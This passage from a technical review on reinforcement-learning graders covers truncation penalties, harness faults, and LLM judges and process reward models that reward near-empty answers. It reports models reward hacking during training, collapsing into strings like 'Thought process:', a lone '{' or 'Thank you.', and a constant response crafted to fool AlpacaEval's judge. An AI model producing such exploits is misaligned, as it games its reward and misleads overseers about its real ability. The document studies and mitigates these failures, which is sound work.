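Training runs limit how much text a model can produce, and the grader must give some reward to a run that hits the limit. In *RUBAS*, a method for training agents to use tools safely, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) give every such run −0.5. A run that finishes gets a rubric score between −1 and 1, minus 0.6 if the reasoning before its final response is empty. They added this deduction because a model might drop its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. (A single word of reasoning would avoid it, since the rule tests only for an empty trace.)

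The rubric score is 2p − 1, where p is the weighted share of criteria that the run meets. A finished run can therefore score as low as −1, or −1.6 if its reasoning is empty. It scores below the −0.5 penalty for being cut off when p is less than 25%, or less than 55% with empty reasoning. This can happen on the harmful requests that make up 2,000 of the 2,353 training tasks. Under the published weights, an agent that passes the criteria for tool arguments but fails all those for tool use and for its response scores −0.83. If seven of the eight runs in a GRPO group do this and the eighth keeps generating text until it is cut off, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.65, as large as a lone perfect run would get.

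On average, the incentive is the opposite. When Loye and colleagues scored sampled runs with five separately generated sets of rubrics, runs on harmful tasks averaged about −0.30, which is above −0.5. But the risk comes from individual prompts on which nearly every attempt is unsafe.

The training results don't show that models learned to exploit this flaw. One comparison method has the same flaw, because it gives 1 for a safe finished run, −1 for an unsafe one and −0.5 for a run that was cut off. One of the three models trained with it, GLM-4.7-Flash, collapsed into repetitive text or stopped calling tools. The same model also collapsed under a rule that gave cut-off runs 0, the lowest reward possible under that rule, so the flaw may not explain the collapse, even though it looks like the predicted failure. *RUBAS* itself didn't cause a collapse in any of the three models.

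Lowering the cut-off penalty below −1.6 would remove the incentive, but an agent that ran out of space while reading a harmless file would then score lower than one that finished a harmful task. The fixed penalty is also a problem for safety training because it ignores what the agent did before the limit. An agent that has already called a forbidden tool can raise its reward from −0.83 to −0.5 by never finishing. Code can check the tool calls in an unfinished run, so a better rule would deduct points for any violations up to the cut-off and then subtract a penalty for not finishing.

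### Empty outputs that the harness caused

Counting every missing answer as zero closes the loophole in ConditionalQA, but it can make a capable model look incapable. An answer can also go missing because of the harness, the software that sends prompts to the model and collects its replies. Berriche and colleagues found several cases:

- In CyberMetric, the prompt's answer template contained a literal placeholder that confused four of the ten models tested. Two of them returned mostly empty outputs. All four gave valid responses once the placeholder was gone.
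- In RedSage-Bench, the harness stopped the model at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced one in its opening reasoning, before it reached an answer. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before grading raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.
- In SecEval, the harness asked GPT-5.4 for at most five tokens, but the hosting service required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The model scored 0.3%, because the grader found answer letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 it scored 81.4%.

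Gemma's result on CTI-Bench needs the same caution. The model scored 100.0% excluding unparseable replies from the denominator and 0.2% including them. These scores are equally misleading about what it knows. With a standardised harness, it scored 70.9%.

A grader can avoid both errors by recording why an answer has no score. *Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmarking system that labels each result as valid, invalid output or execution error. A wrong answer in the right format is valid and scores 0. The system stores no score for results with the other two labels, but counts them as zero in the average, so a model gains nothing by leaving answers out. It also reports how many results got each label. In SecEval, a report of 100% execution errors would have shown readers that the 0.3% measured nothing about GPT-5.4.

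These labels depend on how strictly the benchmark defines a valid output. For a multiple-choice question, Benchy would mark an empty string as invalid because it isn't one of the options. For a free-text question, any string is acceptable, so Benchy would treat an empty answer as valid and score it zero. Evaluators would need to count empty strings separately to notice a CyberMetric-style fault there. Berriche and colleagues also recommend storing the raw outputs so that evaluators can correct the grading later without running the model again.

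In training, the cause of a missing answer also affects what the model learns. If a server fails, scoring the run as zero penalises the model for a failure it didn't cause, so it seems fairer to drop the run from its group. But if the model can cause the failure, for example by starting a program that never ends, dropping those runs lets it avoid penalties on tasks it would have failed. Benchy counts both timeouts and provider failures as execution errors but gives each its own error code. A trainer should use these codes to drop the provider failures and score the timeouts.

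## Language-model judges that accept near-empty answers

The graders described so far gave credit for missing work because of a fault in a scoring rule or a few lines of code. Language-model judges can do this without such a fault, because nothing guarantees that they will give a low score to an output with no content. Some judges usually label a single punctuation mark "correct".

### A constant response at the top of AlpacaEval

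AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark of 805 instructions for chat models. For each instruction, a judge, which is a November 2023 version of GPT-4, picks the better of two responses, one from the tested model and one from a reference model. The main score is a length-controlled win rate, which is the share of wins adjusted for the judge's preference for long responses.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted constant responses to this benchmark. They first had ChatGPT write dozens of persuasive texts, one of which claimed to meet the criteria of accuracy, relevance and completeness. These failed, with the four printed examples scoring between 0.0 and 0.6%. The response "Pick me!" also scored below 1%. A tester who stopped there would have reported a floor score of about zero.

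They then wrote a constant response that exploits the judge's input format, in which the instruction, the two responses and the request for a verdict all arrive as one block of text. A response that imitates the block's layout can confuse the judge about which texts to compare. This response scored 76.8%. Adding a prefix, which a random search had tuned to make the judge choose the response more often, raised the score to 86.5%. The best real model with a verified result scored 57.5%. The search used ten public instructions and none from the benchmark, so keeping a benchmark's questions secret would not have prevented it.

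Length control raised the constant response's win rate by almost ten points, from a raw 76.9%, and raised that of the version without the prefix by 17 points. The adjustment is meant to stop models from winning by writing more, but here it rewarded a short text with no relevant content.

A judge's floor score is the highest score that any constant response can get, so testing a few constants gives only a lower bound on it. A judge that rejects "Pick me!" may still accept another constant response.

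Nobody appears to have published a retest of the structured response on current judges. Results for simpler strings suggest that newer judges differ a lot. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) submitted 14 content-free strings as answers to 471 maths problems and recorded how often each judge accepted them. Of the two judges that date from 2026, Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% and a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7%.

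An elaborate text like the one that won on AlpacaEval mainly threatens leaderboards, where a person can write and submit it. A model in training is very unlikely to produce such a text by chance, but it is much more likely to produce a single brace.

### Why trainers use judges anyway

For maths problems, trainers often use a program that compares the model's answer with the answer key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs. The answers they accepted were almost always right, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. For example, one program rejected 45° because the key gave the angle as π/4. On a set of questions from physics, finance and other subjects, the three programs accepted only 35 to 58% of correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based judge becomes very important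 in training when answers are hard to verify.

To recover these answers, Huang and colleagues kept the program but had a language model recheck the answers that the program rejected. After training with this combination, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% after training with the program alone. However, the program offers no protection against near-empty answers, because it rejects them and they all then go to the language model.

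### Ten answers with no content

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that they came across the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, the response and a reference answer, and output YES or NO. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 fresh questions, 94% of the trained model's responses contained only "Thought Process:", and most of the others were some version of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

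The Qwen judge did well by the usual standard, agreement with human graders. On 500 ordinary responses, its Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) was 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90. But a sample of ordinary responses contains hardly any empty ones, so a judge can do well on it and still accept nearly every empty response.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty answers on a range of judges. Four were a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openers that announce a solution without giving one: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five datasets, three of them in mathematics. The table gives the false-positive rates for some of the judges.

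| Judge | Average over all answers and datasets | Highest for one answer on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Acceptance rates vary widely around these averages, depending on the string and the dataset. On the MATH dataset, General-Verifier, a model fine-tuned to check answers, accepted a blank space 66.8% of the time and a full stop 1.3% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the MATH problems but on none of the 6,000 questions in a multi-subject dataset. A null-response control therefore needs to test the judge with several strings, on the same questions it will be used to grade.

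Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges may accept these answers because they solve the problem themselves, compare their solution with the reference answer, and output YES if the two match, without using the response. They saw Claude 4 do this in some cases. To test the idea, they removed the question from the judge's prompt so the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

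The explanation fits Qwen2.5-72B fairly well, since that model accepted more empty answers on easy arithmetic than on AIME competition problems. It fits LLaMA3-70B less well, because that judge accepted 89% of empty answers on AIME, far more than the share of problems it could have solved. Removing the question is still an easy fix for mathematics, but a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

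Asking the judge to reason before its verdict did not reliably reduce its acceptance of near-empty answers. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on the multi-subject dataset but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

### Training a judge to reject unfinished answers

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues propose training the judge on examples of unfinished answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, such as a remark that one needs to find the mode and the median. They labelled these sentences NO, added them to 160,000 ordinary graded responses, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data. The resulting judge accepted the ten near-empty answers 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, although none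 of the ten was in its training data. Its agreement with human graders was as high as GPT-4o's.

Most of this improvement probably came from the ordinary examples. An earlier judge, fine-tuned from the same model on the 160,000 graded responses alone, already had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning. The unfinished answers helped most with the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. (The fine-tuned judges also used a different prompt from the general-purpose ones, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole drop from 12.6%.)

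Such a judge can still have faults that nobody has tested for. When Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases similar to their openers, they quickly found new ones that worked on GPT-4o, which accepted "Let's do this step by step." on half of the GSM8K problems. Their extra examples cover only the beginnings of solutions, and they note that phrases from the end, where a model says it is checking its work, might need separate examples.

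### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a judge, with a worse result. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that reasons in writing before its verdict, on about 20,000 examples of its own correct judgments. On answers that the comparison program had rejected, training raised the share of correct answers the judge recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

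They then used each judge in GRPO training. With the original judge, training went well and gave the 57.3% average reported above. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward jumped after about 450 steps while the trained model's real accuracy fell. Many of its answers had become a single symbol such as "{" or a long string of random characters. The same thing happened on a second maths dataset after about 400 steps and on the mixed-subject dataset after about 200. In the last case, the model's best score on a graduate-level science test was 35.9%, below the 36.4% it scored before training.

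One of the judge's written justifications shows how a single brace can be marked correct. The reference answer was 0.3 and the submitted answer was "{". The judge filled in the missing number from the reference answer, reading the submission as {0.3}, the set whose only member is 0.3, and concluded that this set was equivalent to the number.

Huang and colleagues next tested 13 types of content-free answer on a range of judges. Their fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8% of them on average, compared with 12.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. Only the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The prompt may account for part of the difference, because including the question made Zhao and colleagues' judges more likely to accept empty answers.

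The prompt probably also explains why the two papers seem to contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted a colon on 87% of MATH problems. Huang and colleagues, whose prompt left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers, found that it accepted single symbols on 0.4% of a different set of maths problems. A false-positive rate therefore depends on both the judge and its prompt, and a trainer who changes the wording has to measure it again.

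An average acceptance rate for a type of answer can also mislead, because a model in training can exploit the judge with just one answer of that type. Huang and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of single-symbol answers. Lyu and colleagues used the same prompt and found that this judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems. If the judge rejects the other symbols, one brace among about eight symbols would be enough to produce the 8.3%.

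Judges that output only a verdict did much better in Huang and colleagues' tests. The two xVerify models were fine-tuned to reply that an answer is correct or incorrect, without any reasoning, and the larger one accepted 0.4% of the content-free answers. In a training run of 550 steps, its reward stayed within 0.004 of a reference grader's. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations: there is no written reasoning for a misleading answer to disrupt, and training on a yes-or-no task teaches the judge to ignore irrelevant text. The second seems more important, because Zhao and colleagues' general-purpose judges also replied with only YES or NO, and some still accepted most empty answers.

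The original 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted single symbols 23.6% of the time, not much less than the fine-tuned judge's 29.5%, yet a model trained against the original judge showed no sign of exploiting it. Huang and colleagues guessed that this model was not capable enough to find the flaw.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues tested a more specific explanation based on exposure, the product of propensity and false-positive rate. They multiply exposure by the number of responses per training step to get the expected number of rewarded responses per step. In one run, about 2% of the model's responses claimed that its "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. With 256 responses per step, about 3 would be rewarded (256 × 0.02 × 0.61).

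Testing this idea required a model that produces such answers often enough. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model trained in the study, almost never does. Of 174,760 responses it gave before training, 19 matched one of the study's 14 patterns. At that rate, even a judge that accepted every match would reward fewer than 0.03 such responses per step.

They therefore trained the model to produce 14 such strings, by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of these with the strings. Thirteen came from Huang and colleagues, including single symbols, random characters, fake system messages and bare claims that the answer is correct. The fourteenth was Zhao and colleagues' "Thought process:". They trained three versions of the model, and each string made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. This let them vary how often the model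 produced a string without changing how often a judge accepted it.

Before each GRPO run they measured both factors. They sampled 4,000 responses from the starting model and submitted each string to the judge on 471 problems. There were seven judges and 36 main runs of 300 steps each:

- 24 runs combined four judges, a set of easy prompts and a set of hard prompts, and the three versions of the model.
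- 9 runs tested three further judges on the hard prompts.
- 3 runs used a model without planted strings, as a control.

A run counted as exploited when a pattern's share of wrong but accepted answers on 100 evaluation problems rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next check.

This happened in 12 runs. The table shows how well four measurements, all available before training, predicted the outcome. The last column uses the AUROC, the probability that a measurement ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one (0.5 is chance).

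| Measurement | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern (of 12) | AUROC, 24 runs with the first four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Inaccuracy of the judge on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate has a high AUROC because many of the patterns are almost never accepted by judges and are therefore easy to rule out. It is much less useful for choosing among the patterns that a judge does accept. The last row is below 0.5, which means the more accurate judges tended to have more exploited patterns. But there were only four judges, and one was very accurate and never exploited, so this shows little more than that accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether a judge can be exploited.

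Exposure also accounts for Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Lyu and colleagues paired both of their 1.5-billion-parameter judges with the same starting models. The fine-tuned judge, which was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%. The original judge, which was 93.3% accurate, accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard prompts, training led to exploitation of the more accurate judge in all three runs and of the less accurate one in only one run. In that run alone, the original judge's highest exposure passed 1.92 rewarded responses per step, which was the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the main runs.

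In the main runs, planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than accidental contamination would. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran a second test with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors pointed to different patterns. Here are two of the six runs, both with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the judge.

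| Run | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | Claim of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | Claim of a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| 2 | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In the first run, the judge was more likely to accept the losing pattern, and in the second, the model was more likely to produce it. In all six runs, the model first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

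Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the first exploited pattern had usually been rewarded a few hundred times by then, so doubling the exposure about halved the number of steps before exploitation began. With only two patterns planted, exploitation began earlier, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step.

### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

All 12 cases occurred on hard prompts, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times, none of the 12 runs led to exploitation, although some patterns there had an exposure as high as 9.4.

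GRPO's scaling of rewards explains much of this. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, giving each accepted response 1 and each rejected one 0. The mean is q and the standard deviation, in the version these runs used, is the square root of 8q(1 − q)/7. An accepted response therefore has the advantage

(1 − q)/√(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

An exploit's advantage is 2.47 if it is the only accepted response in its group of eight, and 0.35 if it is one of seven accepted. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23% of responses on hard prompts and 61 to 67% on easy ones. At these rates, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard prompt as on an easy one. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the ratio would be a little over two.

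The size of the advantage is only part of the explanation, because training also makes an exploit less likely each time the judge rejects it. On average, training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's other responses. The same condition determines whether giving no answer earns more than attempting one. A claim that the judge accepts 61% of the time is well above average when the judge accepts 21% of all responses, but slightly below average when it accepts 64%. On easy prompts, an honest attempt therefore often had the higher expected reward.

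Lyu and colleagues built this into a second score by replacing the false-positive rate with its excess over the judge's average acceptance rate, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. This score also identified the first exploited pattern in all 12 runs, and its AUROC on the first four judges was 0.993. The improvement came mainly from the easy prompts, where plain exposure ranks patterns too high, so the second score is the better choice for training on mixed or easy prompts. The easy and hard prompts also differed in their mix of sources, which weakens the test of difficulty, but the gap in acceptance rates remained when Lyu and colleagues looked at one source alone.

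### Patching one string at a time

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with an added rule that made the judge reject one string. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The model had not been using that pattern, so it exploited the same one as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the model had exploited. The model switched to a different one, starting only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. A rule against a single string therefore gains little time unless the remaining patterns have much lower exposure.

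Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in one of these two runs. In the other, the fake system message had the next highest exposure, and the judge accepted it on 30% of problems. But the judge accepted 26% of all responses in that run, so the message had almost no advantage and the model did not adopt it.

A model may move on to another exploit after the first. In six of the runs, a second pattern rose later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the group's average reward is close to that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain. In one run, claims of a proof, which the judge accepted on 90% of problems, overtook claims of authority, which it accepted on 61%. A trainer who wants to know where a long run will end up should therefore also look at patterns with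 a high false-positive rate, provided that the model still produces them.

### From planted to natural exploits

This evidence comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on maths problems with whole-number answers. A larger model might find exploits that are not among the 14 patterns. The 12 exploited runs also started from only three versions of the model, so they are not 12 independent results. Counting each starting version once and adding the six runs with two planted patterns gives nine cases. Exposure was right in all nine, propensity alone in four and the false-positive rate alone in two.

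None of Lyu and colleagues' three control runs, which had no planted strings, led to exploitation, yet Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both saw models exploit their judges without planting. Scale may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 responses per training step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues. If a model produces content-free answers at the natural rate of 19 in 174,760, one appears about every 36 steps with 256 responses per step and about once per step with 8,192. But each response in a larger batch has less influence on the update, so the risk may not grow in proportion. The models also differed, and the larger ones may have produced such answers more often. The threshold of 1.92 is specific to Lyu and colleagues' setup and may not be safe for training with larger batches.

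An audit before training covers only the patterns on its list, so it makes sense to keep checking during the run. A sudden fall in response length would have revealed the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw, but not the long strings of random characters in Huang and colleagues' run. Huang and colleagues caught the problem by having GPT-4o grade the responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and watching for a gap between its scores and the reward. This works only if the second judge rejects the bad answers that the first accepts. With Zhao and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as an answer more than half the time on GSM8K, so a trainer should test the second judge on near-empty answers too.

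## Step-by-step reward models that teach a model to stop early

Unlike the judges in the previous section, which gave one verdict on a whole response, a process reward model scores every step, so a solution that goes wrong at the end can still earn credit for a good beginning. Trainers want this because a model rewarded only for its final answer learns nothing from problems it never solves. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 88% of 3,000 failed maths solutions contained at least one correct step before the first error. On 8 of 30 competition problems, a model that had failed all 32 attempts found the right answer when it restarted from the correct opening steps of a failed attempt.

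Rewarding individual steps also lets a model earn reward without answering. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models this way, and the models learned to plan without solving, to write a whole solution as one step, and to reply with "Thank you." or nothing.

### How step scores become a training signal

Cheng and colleagues built their process reward model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged whether each step of a maths solution was correct. Their software splits a response into steps at double line breaks, and the model scores each step. On ProcessBench, a standard test of whether a model can find the first error in a solution, it beat the best earlier result by one point.

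Training then has to turn the scores into a value for each step. The standard method adds up the step's own score and all later ones:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗrₙ

Here rₜ is the score of step t, n is the number of steps, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that gives later scores less weight.

Researchers who use process reward models to choose among finished answers usually do something different. They give each answer the score of its worst step and pick the answer with the highest result. Cheng and colleagues brought this rule into training. If step w has the lowest score, then

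Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 for t > w.

The method attributes the worst step's score to that step and all the steps before it, and ignores later steps. In practice, it uses a smooth approximation that multiplies each step's score rₜ by a weight proportional to exp(−rₜ/T). When T is small, the lowest score gets nearly all the weight.

One of their examples is a nine-step response to a question about rotating a complex number. The first three steps are planning and the other six are the solution, which contains errors. The table shows the value of each step under both rules, with γ and T set to 1.

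| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Value, sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Value, smoothed minimum | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

Training with the sum makes the planning more likely and the whole solution less likely, including step 4, which scored 0.90. Training with the minimum makes every step less likely, especially step 5, the first error, whose likelihood falls the most.

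### Three ways to stop solving

The first failure follows from the middle row of values. The process reward model scored planning steps highly, and summing widened the gap between them and the riskier solution steps. In one case, a model had to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms. It wrote seven numbered steps about which identities to use, ending with an instruction to add up the results, but never calculated a number. Cheng and colleagues note that learning a high-scoring pattern isn't always bad, since checking and backtracking can improve a model's reasoning.

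The second failure came from the baseline. In one version, the baseline was the other responses' average score per step, which the trainer subtracted from every step. Suppose that average is 0.2 and two responses each have a total score of 0.8. A response with four steps loses 4 × 0.2 and ends at 0, while a response with one step loses 0.2 and ends at 0.6. The model learned to avoid double line breaks, so the software treated each long solution as a single step. Asked for a median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32, it wrote one unbroken block and answered √545 instead of 30. Cheng and colleagues removed this bias by subtracting a baseline per token and dividing by the maximum response length, which doesn't depend on the number of steps.

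Other formulas increase the number of steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that responses kept gaining steps when the average step score made up 40% of the reward. Padding can raise that average. A solution with three good steps and one bad one scores 75%, and adding six trivial true statements raises the score to 90%. *ScalePRM* also reports a method that shrank solutions to a single step.

The third failure, the most common when the process reward model supplies the whole reward, is that the model being trained replies "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. This happens because the process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a step can depend only on the question and the text up to that point. If a response opens with "Thank you.", the opening gets the same score whether a full solution follows or the response ends there. A high score is reasonable for an opening that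 contains no mathematical error, but the trainer also gives that score to a response that contains nothing else.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats a step's score as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the text so far. This interpretation doesn't help, because on an easy problem the probability is high after a polite opening, since the model will usually go on to solve it. The probability falls to zero if the response ends there, but by then the scorer has already given its score. The judges that accepted "Thought process:" had a different weakness, since they scored the complete response, in which nothing followed those words.

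### Cutting a solution before its mistake

Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 2.0, 1.9 and −1.1, and γ is 1. The table compares the whole solution with two shorter versions.

| Response | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 2.8 | −1.1 |
| First two steps | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| First step only | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Stopping before the error scores higher than finishing under both rules, so the minimum rule alone does not remove the incentive to stop early. In one respect it strengthens that incentive, because adding a step, even a correct one, can never raise the minimum. If the third step were correct and scored 1.5, the full solution would score higher than the two-step version under the sum (5.4 versus 3.9) but lower under the minimum (1.5 versus 1.9).

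When the reward is the sum of the step scores, whether the model gains by attempting the third step depends on its accuracy. If a correct third step scores 1.9 and a wrong one −1.1, attempting it raises the expected reward when the chance of success is above 1.1/3.0, or about 37%. When the reward is the minimum step score, a third step can't raise it, so even a model that is certain to succeed only ties with one that stops after two steps.

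Even so, the minimum rule worked far better in training, likely because the two rules have different effects on ordinary failed solutions. Under the sum, a response like the nine-step one already trains the model to plan and then stop. Under the minimum, the same response makes planning less likely too, so training can reinforce a very short reply only after the model produces one by chance, which keeps its exposure to the fault low at first. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how often their models produced such replies. They attribute the difference to the fact that a sum grows with the number of steps, while a minimum stays within the range of a single score.

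### What happened in the training runs

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 maths problems. In some runs, the step scores were the only reward. In others, a program also checked the final answer on a random tenth of the problems and added 1 to the reward if it was correct. The last column gives the average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, where the model scored 39.5% before this training.

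| Step scores | Problems with checkable answers | Course of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | None | Collapsed at step 25 | About 30% at step 80 |
| Summed | 10% | Collapsed at step 25 | About 30% at step 80 |
| Minimum | None | Reward hacking at step 270 | 49.3% at best checkpoint |
| Minimum | 10% | Stable | 53.3% at best checkpoint |
| Not used | 100% | Stable | 48.3% at best checkpoint |

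At step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the step-based reward kept rising. Every run that relied on step scores alone eventually failed this way, producing irrelevant or empty replies. The 49.3% figure comes from a checkpoint saved before the failure. Someone training without checkable answers would have had trouble choosing that checkpoint, because the reward did not drop when accuracy did.

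The evidence that checkable answers stabilise training is stronger than the evidence that they raise accuracy. Most of the gain from 49.3% to 53.3% comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the mixed run scored 82.5% and the run with step scores alone scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed run averaged about 46% and the step-score run about 45%. The mixed runs also scored higher on two other base models, by two and three points.

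A tenth of the problems was enough, even though "Thank you." still earned its step score on the other nine tenths. This was probably the same spillover between prompts that Che and colleagues found, but in a helpful direction. The reward for answering some problems seems to have kept the model answering the rest.

Training can still collapse at a proportion of one tenth, as it did in the summed run. A run with the minimum rule on Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed after Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. At step 361 the answer checker began to accept some very long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed by step 365. Scoring such responses 0 helped little, because the model began to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

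Running the null-response control with both "Thank you." and an empty string can catch the empty replies before training. The reference control would not reveal the problem, because a correct solution gets high scores throughout. A more useful test is to cut solutions short after each step and score every version with the rule that training will use. Under the minimum rule, with no reward for the final answer, every shortened version of a correct solution scores at least as high as the whole. Under the sum, the test also needs solutions with errors, because a correct solution's score may rise with every step, and the grader would then pass.

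### Partial credit that an early end takes back

Reinforcement-learning researchers had found a safe form of partial credit by 1999. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes the kind of failure this method prevents. Two researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near its starting point.

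Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that can express how promising the state is. The agent's extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Riding away from the goal then loses as much reward as riding towards it gained, apart from discounting. Ng and colleagues showed that adding this reward to the task's own reward leaves the best policies unchanged. They also showed that any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some tasks, unless it only rescales the task's own reward.

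The guarantee depends on how an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the rewards over an episode of N moves. The potentials of the states in between cancel, which leaves

total with shaping = total without shaping + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every attempt at a problem, so it doesn't affect which attempt scores higher. The final potential Φ(s_N) depends on where the agent stops, so it can change which attempt scores higher. Grześ therefore requires a potential of zero in any state where an episode ends, even if the episode only ran out of steps. In his counterexample, one end state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the agent gets 1,000 for the worthless end state and 110 for the good one.

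In a three-state example of the condition, the potential is 0 at the start, 0.6 at the half-finished state and 0 at the end. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, and γ is 1.

| What the model does | Reward for reaching halfway | Reward for the last move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | None | 0 | 0 |
| Gets halfway, then stops | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Gets halfway, then answers wrongly | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
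| Gets halfway, then answers correctly | 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 |

The model earns credit for reaching halfway but loses it if it stops there. If it kept the 0.6 credit, it would earn more reward on average by stopping whenever its chance of finishing correctly was below 60%.

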